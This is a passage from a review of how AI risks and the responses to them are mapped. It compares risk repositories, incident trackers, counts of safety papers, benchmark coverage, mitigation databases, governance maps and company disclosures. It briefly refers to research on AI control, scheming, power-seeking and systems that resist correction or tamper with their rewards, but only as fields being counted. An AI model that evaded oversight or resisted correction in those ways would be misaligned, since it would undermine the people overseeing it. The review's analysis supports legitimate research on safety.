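| Unfair discrimination | 63% | No | 115 |
| False or misleading information | 37% | Yes | 105 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | Yes | 8 at most |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | Yes | About 6 |
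| Power centralization | 41% | Yes | Very few |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | Yes | Very few |

False information features fairly prominently in the repository, the expert panel's answers and the incident reports, so a reader can be confident that it is a real problem that people have noticed. Agreement between the repository and the panel alone would be less convincing, because many of the same people write frameworks and answer surveys. The incident reports strengthen the evidence because most come from outside that group.

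Four of the panel's five most severe risks have hardly any recorded incidents, but this doesn't show that the experts were wrong. They estimated what could happen by 2030, including disasters that have never happened, and incident records can't test that forecast until then. The incident counts are also too old to reflect the AI systems of 2026. Power centralization and AI races would be hard to record as incidents even if they were already doing great damage. But the few recorded incidents don't support the experts' estimates for these risks either, so those estimates rest mainly on argument.

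Past incidents do give a reason to keep watching simpler systems. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found only a weak link so far between a model's capability and its likelihood of causing harm. Many incidents involved systems built for a single purpose. A policy that follows the panel's ranking and concentrates on the most capable models could miss much of the harm people already report.

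Fraud is the clearest case of a risk that frameworks may underrate. It accounted for 20% of incidents in the set of 988 and about 27% in the later version of the tracker, yet 63% of the repository's documents don't mention it. The count is high partly because the category is broad, covering fake sexual images and cheating at school as well as financial scams. Even so, there are enough reports that anyone writing a new framework should have a good reason for leaving fraud out.

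A low score on all three counts is hard to interpret. AI welfare has almost no coverage in the repository, the panel had no suitable scale for rating it, and none of the tracker's 13 types of harm is defined as harm to an AI system. The panel and the tracker could not have measured this risk properly however serious it was, so their low scores add no evidence to the repository's low coverage.

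## Maps of who researches what

Risk lists and incident reports don't show how many researchers study each risk, so several groups have counted the research itself by sorting papers or test questions into categories. In an early count, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that research had increased a lot since 2015 but very little of it dealt with concrete policies.

Later counts cover far more papers. They differ on how big the field is and which parts of it have little research, mostly because the teams defined "safety" differently and searched different sources.

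### What AI companies publish

Funders of safety research don't want to pay for work that AI companies would do anyway. To help them, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause accidents or enable misuse on a large scale. They searched the companies' websites and arXiv for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper qualified if a company had put it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. They put each of the 80 papers they found in one of 11 categories.

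| Category | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Improve how people's preferences guide a model's training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Study and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 |
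| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with formal guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build small misbehaving models to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Keep a model safe to use even if it has bad aims | 0 |

The count of zero for multi-agent safety is too low, as Delaney and colleagues point out. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate. The search missed work like this when the first author was from elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to it, or the title lacked the right keywords. An error in Delaney and colleagues' code also excluded some papers from the first version of the report, which is still online.

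Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered which topics companies have reasons to study. Training on human feedback makes chatbots more useful as well as safer, which gives companies a commercial reason to work on it. Building a deceptive model to study has little commercial value, and it could invite regulation or serve as evidence in court that the company knew its products might be unsafe. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside funding, and expected companies to do more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

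In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also covered Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search and then a language model reduced these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model also put each paper in one of eight categories. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

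Strauss and colleagues also searched the generative AI papers for words connected with products in use, such as "hospital", "misinformation", "addictive" and "copyrighted material". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Companies had 8 papers on misinformation and universities had 53, after adjusting for shared authorship. The counts were much closer for factual and coding errors (24 and 28), perhaps because customers complain about such errors.

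They conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. However, the 4% is a share of all generative AI papers. Only 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability of any kind, so 4% is less negligible than it sounds. The keyword matching also misses some relevant papers and counts some irrelevant ones. A paper on patients could be missed if it used none of the listed medical terms. Any paper with the word "financial" in its abstract counts towards finance, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. The count for risks after release is too low because the model classified several papers on sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user) under alignment.

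The general pattern is probably right, since both the categories and the keywords point to it. How large the gap is remains uncertain.

### How the definition of safety changes the count

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* to correct the impression that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and finished the search on 1 November 2023. The search returned 2,666 records. They found 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 in total.

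The review sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The next was lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", contains theoretical work on systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and the few papers that directly discuss extinction.

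Two features of the search favour this result. The search term "robust" brings in papers on noisy data, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no safety-related motive. They also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people who worry about extinction often publish. They acknowledge this. Their review is good evidence that journals and conferences publish plenty of practical safety engineering, but we can't use it to estimate what share of all safety work concerns extinction.

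Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defined safety research much more narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. They put most work on robustness in a separate reliability class and most work on social bias under ethics. They used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, dated 2020 to 2025.

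This gave 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (761), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses, 422) or alignment training (398). Twenty-eight were about control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biological risks. Silva and Oduro remark that the field has published almost no research on the catastrophes that motivate it.

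That conclusion goes too far. The study leaves out preprints, workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers would often publish a test for dangerous capabilities. It also assigns each paper only one main category, and some of the interpretability and red-teaming papers may well be motivated by concern about catastrophic risks.

Silva and Oduro mainly argue that AI safety ignores harm to Black people. Only eight of the safety papers mention race in the abstract, and none names a Black community. They admit that this is partly because their definition puts most research on bias under ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, in any class, and found that three described racial harm as a safety problem. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the model classified the papers. More than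 half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the papers in the study. Even within ethics, only 77 papers name Black communities.

Silva and Oduro also tested directly how much definitions matter. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, had used 216 keywords and a language model to collect 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classed 45% as purely safety, 46% as purely ethics and the rest as mixed. Their definition of safety included robustness and explanations of how models work. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of these safety papers in their own collection, and only 27% of them counted as safety under their narrower definition. Of the matched ethics papers, 81% kept the same label. People seem to agree fairly well on what AI ethics is, but much less on what AI safety is.

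The field's measured growth also depends on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro found that safety rose from 1.5% of conference papers in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched many of the same conferences by keyword, included topics such as discrimination and factual errors, and found that safety rose from about 9% of papers in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. Both results can be right if research on highly capable models grew quickly while older safety topics grew at about the same rate as other research.

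### Harms to users' minds

Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for research on addiction to chatbots and on deskilling, which happens when people rely on AI so much that their own abilities decline. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, ten dealt with cognitive or mental health. Among papers from 2022 to 2025, they found two on addiction and none on deskilling. The documents that seven AI developers published about their models in those years also covered these risks far less than hate speech or cyberattacks.

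Strauss and colleagues found much the same. Their search for behavioural risks, such as persuasion and sycophancy, matched 22 papers, none of which covered addiction or relationships between people and chatbots.

Both teams looked mainly at computer science, though. Psychologists and doctors who study chatbot dependence are more likely to publish in their own journals, and Chalkidis and Søgaard cite research from outside the conferences they searched. A third of the general frameworks in the MIT repository also mention overreliance. The gap is in work by the people who design and train the models, and it matters because they are the ones who could change how a chatbot behaves.

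Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for it. Regulations already cover hate speech and illegal content, companies profit when people use their products more, and university researchers tend to follow the companies' lead. An offensive sentence is also much easier to spot than a gradual loss of skill over hundreds of conversations. These explanations are plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say they relied heavily on their own perception.

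### Counting test questions

Benchmarks also suggest what developers pay attention to. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice turns these into specific commitments. The code lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that could lead to large-scale harm. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks test for them.

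They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labelled each question by which of the code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its chance-corrected agreement with human experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (1 is perfect agreement).

| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
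| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding or clashing with other AI systems | 0 |

There is less testing than the large numbers suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination under the labels used. TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to provoke false statements, supplies fewer than 800. Another benchmark, BBQ, accounts for 96% of the bias questions, so bias would have looked neglected if Prandi and colleagues had left it out.

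The choice of benchmarks also affects the small numbers. Prandi and colleagues found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported results on a biosecurity test from SecureBio, but the test is not among the six benchmarks, which may be why so few questions concern weapons. The team also excluded coding tests, and knew that companies commissioned confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo.

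Some of the labels look doubtful. One of the six benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions written by subject experts. The model labelled 1,852 of them as testing for hallucination and the same number as testing whether an AI system tends to use its abilities harmfully. It probably gave both labels to the same questions, and it is hard to see how most of an expert exam could test for a tendency to cause harm. The human experts checked only 30 questions from this benchmark.

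The team then combined the labels into the code's four main risks. Loss of control had 0.4% coverage and harmful manipulation had 88%, but almost all of that 88% came from questions about hallucination and bias. Questions that test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive make up 0.3% of the total.

The numbers are good evidence for a narrower finding, that a company reporting only these six benchmarks would have shown almost nothing about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. Suitable tests may still have existed elsewhere. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 35 times as many benchmarks as Prandi and colleagues examined. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that tests models on questions from 19 public benchmarks, chosen to cover all four of the code's main risks.

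*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 benchmarks for AI agents and reports that most risk categories now have at least one. Six benchmarks deal mainly with autonomy and control. The paper also examines how each benchmark works. In one category, all nine benchmarks run in an artificial environment with restricted tools, and only two measure usefulness as well as safety (an agent can be safe simply by refusing every request). None of the 40 benchmarks tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space.

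### An index by people who follow the field

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) organises about 800 links by research agenda (a shared line of work, such as detecting lies). The reviewers followed the field for a year, reading alignment papers on arXiv, posts on the Alignment Forum and a lot of Twitter. This was their third annual edition, and they call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

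Entries contain more than lists of papers. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), for example, explains how the work is supposed to reduce risk, names some of the people involved and has a field for the estimated number of staff. A conventional search would find this information only if the papers included it. The index also covers preprints and forum posts, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly had to leave out.

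The disadvantage is that nobody could repeat the process and expect the same list. Arb Research chose to leave out misuse, policy and AI rights, so readers can't use the index to judge whether those subjects are neglected. The reviewers say they mostly capture work that is easy to write up as a paper, even though they try to include early ideas. The index also contained mistakes. A reader involved in an agenda at the company AE Studio reported that the titles of all three of its listed outputs were invented, although the links were correct, and that a listed critique didn't seem to exist. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible, but the reviewers say they wrote the text themselves and used language models for specific tasks.

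The project's website also counts agendas by the problem they address. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and six for corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown. These counts don't measure how much work goes into each problem, because agendas vary in size. One agenda in the review has 44 outputs and another has two.

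### Gaps that appear in more than one map

The table compares Delaney and colleagues' company papers, Silva and Oduro's conference papers and the links in the shallow review. The categories don't match exactly. For the review, the second row is the total of the entries on weapons, autonomy and self-replication tests.

| Area | Company papers, 2022–2024 | Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Review links, 2025 |
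|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 761 (35%) | About 200 (25%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 9 (11%) | 11 (0.5%) | 22 (3%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 (1%) | 24 (3%) |
| Control | 0 | 2 (0.1%) | 22 (3%) |

Interpretability is one of the largest areas in all three maps, despite their different inclusion rules.

Multi-agent safety is the gap with the strongest evidence. Its count is low in every column, the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions on it, and Strauss and colleagues noticed little company research on agents of any kind. Each result has a weakness, such as the DeepMind work that Delaney and colleagues' search missed, but the weaknesses differ, so they are unlikely to explain all of the low counts. Together, these results are better evidence of a gap than the MIT repository's low count for multi-agent risks.

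The first two columns show almost no work on control, and the third shows a fair amount. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that was explicitly presented as control research. The review lists 22 outputs for 2025. The subject was new, and new work tends to appear in preprints and forum posts before it reaches a conference. The growth fits Delaney and colleagues' prediction, though their prediction was about companies and the review covers the whole field.

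Silva and Oduro probably found few dangerous-capability tests in the conference papers because of where they looked. Their study excluded the conference tracks for benchmarks, and companies run many of these tests themselves and publish them on their own websites. The zeros for loss of control in *Bench-2-CoP* also come from one small selection of benchmarks, and later maps of benchmarks don't show the same zeros.

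Sometimes several maps agree because they miss the same research. Juric and colleagues found little policy research in 2020, Strauss and colleagues found little at AI companies, and Silva and Oduro classed only 28 of their safety papers as governance or policy. These maps are weak evidence of a shortage of policy research, because lawyers and political scientists seldom publish at machine learning conferences, and Silva and Oduro counted another 183 papers on governance and law under ethics.

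### What a paper count leaves out

The number of papers on a subject is a poor guide to how many people work on it. The shallow review estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, its term for repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its answers, but it lists only 18 outputs for them. It lists 44 for sparse coding, a single interpretability technique. Someone counting only outputs would conclude that interpretability received far more effort, though the headcount estimate is rough and much of what the people in iterative alignment do is ordinary product development.

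Companies have good reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues mention that publishing a safety method would help competitors if it also makes models more capable, and that describing a defence can help attackers get around it. Some employees also don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite speculation that the company was withholding research for competitive reasons. If so, it may have been doing more research while publishing fewer papers.

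Papers also vary in size, and many have authors from several institutions. Strauss and colleagues partly correct for this with fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half the paper and half its citations. This reduces the companies' count of safety papers from 383 to 255. The method still treats all of a paper's authors as equal contributors and every paper as the same amount of work.

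Citations measure influence better than paper counts do, but a few famous papers dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues counted 17,709 citations to OpenAI's generative AI papers. They noticed that their data seemed to omit one OpenAI paper, on training models to follow instructions, which alone had about 13,000. Including it would have raised the company's total by nearly three quarters.

None of these measures tracks progress. Red-teaming is the second-largest safety category in Silva and Oduro's study, and its count rises by one whether a paper presents a new way to break a model's safeguards or a defence that someone defeats the following year. If researchers found a defence that worked, they would have less reason to write about the problem, and the count might well fall.

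## Maps of proposed responses: mitigations, laws and company disclosures

Governments, standards bodies, companies and academics have published many lists of mitigations, which are actions that make an AI risk less likely or less harmful. These lists include retraining a model, hiring an auditor and setting up a complaints line. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has mapped laws and other governance documents, the public statements of large companies, and frameworks that recommend mitigations. The maps of laws and company statements use the 24 subdomains of its risk taxonomy.

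### 2,206 proposals from 47 documents

The AI Risk Mitigation Repository, published in 2026, is a database of recommended actions. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, the team screened more than 12,000 records from Scopus, arXiv and Crossref (an index of academic publications) and consulted 104 experts, who nominated another 90 documents. The team kept 47 documents from 2018 to 2026, about half of them from 2025, and extracted 2,206 mitigations. As in the risk repository, several entries can describe the same thing, so the number of different actions is probably much smaller.

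The team included documents that propose a structured list or framework of mitigations that applies across sectors, and excluded those about a single sector, type of AI system or risk. These criteria exclude most papers that test a mitigation, because an experiment usually examines one defence against one problem. For example, they exclude a paper that measures whether filtering personal details out of training data prevents leaks, but can admit a framework that recommends such filtering without offering any evidence.

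The team grouped the mitigations into categories and revised them after feedback from 45 experts. It then classified each mitigation with help from a language model and checked the results against human reviewers.

### Coding one mitigation in six ways

The repository's main taxonomy has two axes, domain (what a mitigation aims to achieve) and instrument (how it creates change). Each mitigation also has codes for who carries it out, when in an AI system's life this happens, which risk it addresses and which part of risk management it supports.

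A company might pay outside hackers to test whether its new model helps people break into computer systems, then fix any problems before release. A legislature could pursue the same aim by requiring companies to do this. The table labels both responses in ordinary words, not with the repository's category names.

| Question | Company hires outside testers | Legislature requires outside tests |
|---|---|---|
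| Domain: what is the aim? | Released models that give hackers less help | The same |
| Instrument: how does it create change? | Testing, then repairs | A legal duty |
| Actor: who carries it out? | Developer | Government |
| Lifecycle stage: when? | Before deployment | Before deployment |
| Risk addressed | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Risk-management function | Finding and reducing the risk | Overseeing how companies manage it |

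The actor in the last column is debatable, since the legislature passes the law but companies do the testing. Still, separating the goal from the instrument lets a policymaker look up different ways of reaching the same goal, which a single list of categories would put in different places.

### What the 2025 version counted

The repository grew out of a quicker project, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes as an evidence scan.

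| | 2025 scan | 2026 repository |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Documents the team already knew, their references, social media and publications from relevant organisations | Three databases and 104 experts |
| Documents | 13, from 2023 to 2025 | 47, from 2018 to 2026 |
| Mitigations | 831 | 2,206 |
| Main taxonomy | 4 categories with 23 subcategories | Two axes, domain and instrument |

In 2025, the team tried grouping mitigations by risk-management stage, lifecycle stage, actor, risk, and whether they changed the technology or people's behaviour. It had to settle on one scheme, and chose one that combined lifecycle stage with the distinction between technology and behaviour. Risk-management stage, lifecycle stage, actor and risk are now coded separately.

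The old categories were uneven. Two of the 23 subcategories, testing and auditing (127 mitigations) and risk management (125), held 30% of the total. Data governance came next with 57, followed by monitoring after deployment (50) and risk disclosure (44). The top two were large partly because they were loosely defined. "Risk management" covered both assessing a laboratory's safety framework and updating the checks an organisation makes before it buys generative AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative worried that a company could do almost anything about risk and claim to be practising risk management.

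Model alignment was among the subcategories that the frameworks rarely mentioned. The team highlighted this because it considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophes. But the low count is poor evidence that researchers neglect alignment, because the frameworks mostly advise organisations on their procedures, and Delaney and colleagues found plenty of alignment research when they counted company papers. The count does suggest that someone who relied on these frameworks would read little about alignment.

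Most of the 13 documents concerned organisations that develop or deploy the most advanced systems. The team knew much less about what regulators, business customers or members of the public could do. Many mitigations also had no stated risk. "Conduct regular audits", for example, could apply to nearly any risk, so a coder naming the risk must sometimes infer which one the writer meant.

The team had planned to rely heavily on language models for the 2025 scan. But the models sometimes missed mitigations, merged several into one or added some that weren't in the document, so team members went back through the documents by hand and reviewed every classification. The models were from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

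### Laws and other governance documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* classifies more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. The documents come from CSET's AGORA archive, and the current results use a copy from 23 March 2026. A language model labels each document by the risks it covers, its sector, the actors it affects, the lifecycle stages it applies to, its technical scope and its legislative status.

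Most of the documents are American, and a large share are federal proposals, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the patterns reflect this collection's priorities. A bill that never passes still adds to a risk's coverage unless the user filters by legislative status, and it could add to coverage again if a member of Congress reintroduces it.

AI welfare is among the least covered risks here, as it is in the risk repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that low coverage may reflect a general lack of attention to a subject rather than anything particular to lawmaking. It also discards the finding that governance failure is among the most covered risks, because the model misapplied that category. The error may have arisen because a law that creates an oversight body discusses governance throughout.

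People noticed that error, but smaller ones would be harder to spot. The 2025 pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A larger validation study was still under way when the current map came out.

Governance documents most often mention risks in connection with deploying, operating and monitoring a system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stage* calls this a "post-hoc framing", meaning that the documents address risks late. The risk repository has a similar emphasis on later stages, and the same caution about when harms occur applies here.

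A document can also mention a risk without requiring anyone to act. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scores 21 policy instruments against a list of risks and finds that in nearly nine out of ten combinations, the instrument either doesn't mention the risk or addresses it in language with no practical force. Scoring practical force is useful because a simple count of mentions would miss it. The post's list of near-empty categories is less convincing because it includes specific responses to risks, such as "capability atrophy safeguards" and "crisis coordination mechanisms". A grid with rows this narrow will have many empty cells even if lawmakers have been active.

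### What large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 large companies say publicly about AI risks. They took the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. To estimate results for the largest 1,000, they counted each company in the random sample nine times.

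They searched company websites in January and February 2026 and used an AI agent to look for more documents. In June, they emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The final collection has 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model coded each passage about AI for any of the 24 risks the company acknowledged there, and a person checked every resulting combination of company and risk. A company could get credit for recognising that a risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response.

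Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62% (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). For some of the risks, the table shows both the acknowledgement rate and the share of frameworks in the risk repository that mention the risk.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | Repository documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 41% | 19% | 63% |
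| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% | 60% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11% | 37% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% | 56% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 25% | 11% | 32% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Under 1% | 26% |
| Misaligned goals | 2% | Under 1% | 49% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | Under 1% | 7% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% | 41% |

Saeri and colleagues compared these rates with the severity ratings from their Delphi study and found no clear relationship. The correlation was −0.16, but with only 23 risks, the confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate link in either direction is possible. Weapons and cyberattacks is the only risk in the panel's top five that many companies acknowledge. But the category includes both ordinary hacking and biological weapons, so companies and experts may mean different things by it. A bank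 that writes about AI-assisted hackers, for example, is probably not referring to biological weapons.

Saeri and colleagues call power centralization, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities blind spots, but companies may be aware of the first two. Companies use annual reports to tell investors what could hurt the business, and a company that gains power from AI has little reason to list that as a danger. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point, citing research that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public. The zeros are good evidence that outsiders can't learn about these risks from company documents, but weak evidence about what executives know.

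The result for misaligned goals is harder to excuse because only two of the 13 companies that build general-purpose models acknowledged the risk, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. The other 87 companies might reasonably leave misalignment to others. The sample omits several developers of the most capable models because they weren't publicly listed.

Companies were somewhat more likely to mention a risk if the Delphi panel had rated their sector as vulnerable to it. For each extra point on the five-point vulnerability scale, the share of companies acknowledging the risk was 7.4 percentage points higher. Technology companies write more about AI, which may explain part of this association. Companies still left out 77% of the risks to which experts considered their sector extremely vulnerable.

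Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample fund the wider MIT project. Saeri and colleagues say that no funder influenced the data or the analysis.

Larger studies of annual reports show that disclosure is growing but shallow. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the United Kingdom. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Jaworski classed the discussion of AI risk as substantive in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports, and just seven reports in the whole collection disclosed actual harm. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers annual filings by more than 7,000 American companies, which mainly discussed legal and competitive worries, according to a summary by Saeri and colleagues.

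### Mitigations without a named risk

Saeri and colleagues also looked for mitigations in the company documents. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported at least one mitigation and 68 acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any of the risks. The team had planned to link each mitigation to the risk it addressed but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail.

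Existing reporting schemes don't require companies to link their mitigations to specific risks. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme, received reports from 24 organisations in its first round. Its second version, released in May 2026, has more structured questions, but none about which mitigation addresses which risk. A company could describe its procedure for managing AI risk without naming any risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is stricter about the measures themselves, since it requires organisations to list every control and justify including or excluding it.

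The MIT AI Risk Initiative has proposed a reporting standard, PRIMER, so that organisations describe mitigations consistently. This would make companies easier to compare, but the descriptions would help outsiders much more if each one named a risk, as Saeri and colleagues recommend for reporting frameworks in general.

### Proposed, adopted and effective

The mitigation repository explicitly covers what people have proposed, not what organisations use or how well it works. A search could therefore return a long list without showing whether any organisation uses the measures or whether they work. This would happen if 20 frameworks each recommended the same five measures against leaks of personal data: filtering the training data, testing the model before release, hiring an auditor, monitoring use and training staff.

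| What someone counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries in the database | 100 |
| Different measures | 5 |
| Measures that at least one company uses | 3 |
| Measures that anyone has tested against leaks | 0 |

The number of mitigations listed for a risk does not show whether any of them work. A reader who filtered the database by risk would see 100 mitigations and might wrongly conclude that the problem was under control. Researchers could test one of these, filtering training data, by training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on filtered data, and counting how often each reveals personal details. But a paper on that experiment alone would not change the count, whatever its result, because the inclusion rules exclude documents about a single risk.

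The 13 documents in the 2025 scan include proposals that were never adopted, such as California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Published commitments can also fall well short of adoption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve leading developers' policies for handling catastrophic risks. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied every competitor's best practice would have scored 54%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

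*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the 2025 taxonomy for relying only on published frameworks, and adds categories based on what organisations did after real incidents. This is evidence that organisations adopted these responses, but it doesn't by itself show whether the responses worked. For example, a record that a company withdrew a faulty chatbot doesn't show whether the same failure would have happened again otherwise.

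Expert opinion is another substitute for testing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts on how effective they believe various measures to be. Their answers are probably a better guide than the number of times a measure appears in frameworks, since experts can reject a popular idea. But these judgements are still predictions, and the survey is also one of the 13 documents in the 2025 scan, where each measure it proposes counts the same as an untested suggestion from anyone else.

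Risk disclosure has 44 entries in that scan, and research on it outside AI shows what stronger evidence would look like. Saeri and colleagues cite Downar and colleagues' 2021 study of a British rule that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, which gives some reason to think the rule changed their behaviour. A similar study for AI would need a harm that people can measure as reliably as emissions, and comparable companies that didn't have to report it.

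## Evidence gap maps: the AI and equity map and the proposal for AI safety

An evidence gap map can show which proposed mitigations researchers have tested, which databases of mitigations don't show. The Campbell Collaboration and the EPPI Centre at University College London have built a large map about AI and equity (fairness between groups of people). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, has proposed gap maps for AI safety. One reader replied that people would first have to agree on which outcomes to measure. Much of the research on AI risk has this problem.

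### The map of AI and equity

The team put its map online in January 2024, after consulting the American Institutes for Research. EPPI Centre's *Artificial intelligence and equity* (2024) gives the map's question as "What are the possible impacts of artificial intelligence on equity?" The team was concerned that organisations often use AI to make decisions with little transparency, despite documented risks that it could worsen existing inequities.

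The AI and equity map classifies each record by topic domain (the field in which people use or study AI) and equity domain (the kind of unfairness involved), not by intervention and outcome as Campbell maps usually do. A cell can therefore show that many papers discuss unfair AI in health care, but not whether anyone has tested a way to make it fairer.

The team searched 19 databases for research on AI and equity. It used a language model to screen and then code the records, and checked samples by hand. In November 2024, it searched again and used a newer model to rescreen and recode every record.

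| | January 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Records found | 34,541, including 8,485 duplicates | 10,380 more |
| Language model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Relevant records that the model kept | 95% | 100%, from a check of 221 records |
| Records coded without error | 86% | 90% of 157 |
| Records with minor errors | 12% | 7% |
| Records with serious errors | About 2% | 3% |

The first round left 6,628 records in the map. If the model kept 95% of the relevant ones, it wrongly rejected about 350.

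These checks suggest that the map's large patterns are reliable, but its small cells are less so. In the second round, the team checked 175 records that the model had accepted and found that 13 (7%) didn't meet the criteria. (The EPPI Centre reports this as a specificity of 93%, but the share of accepted records that meet the criteria is usually called precision.) Another four had no equity code, so they could be missing from the grid. Errors at this rate hardly matter in a cell with 500 records, but in a cell that should hold only one or two, one wrongly included paper could hide a gap, and one missing paper could make the map show a gap that doesn't exist.

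A few areas of the full map contain so much research that users can see little difference between cells. The team therefore made a second version that leaves out computer science, work on mitigating bias, and a general equity category for unspecified "bias". EPPI Centre's *AI and equity* describes this version as better for seeing the smaller topics.

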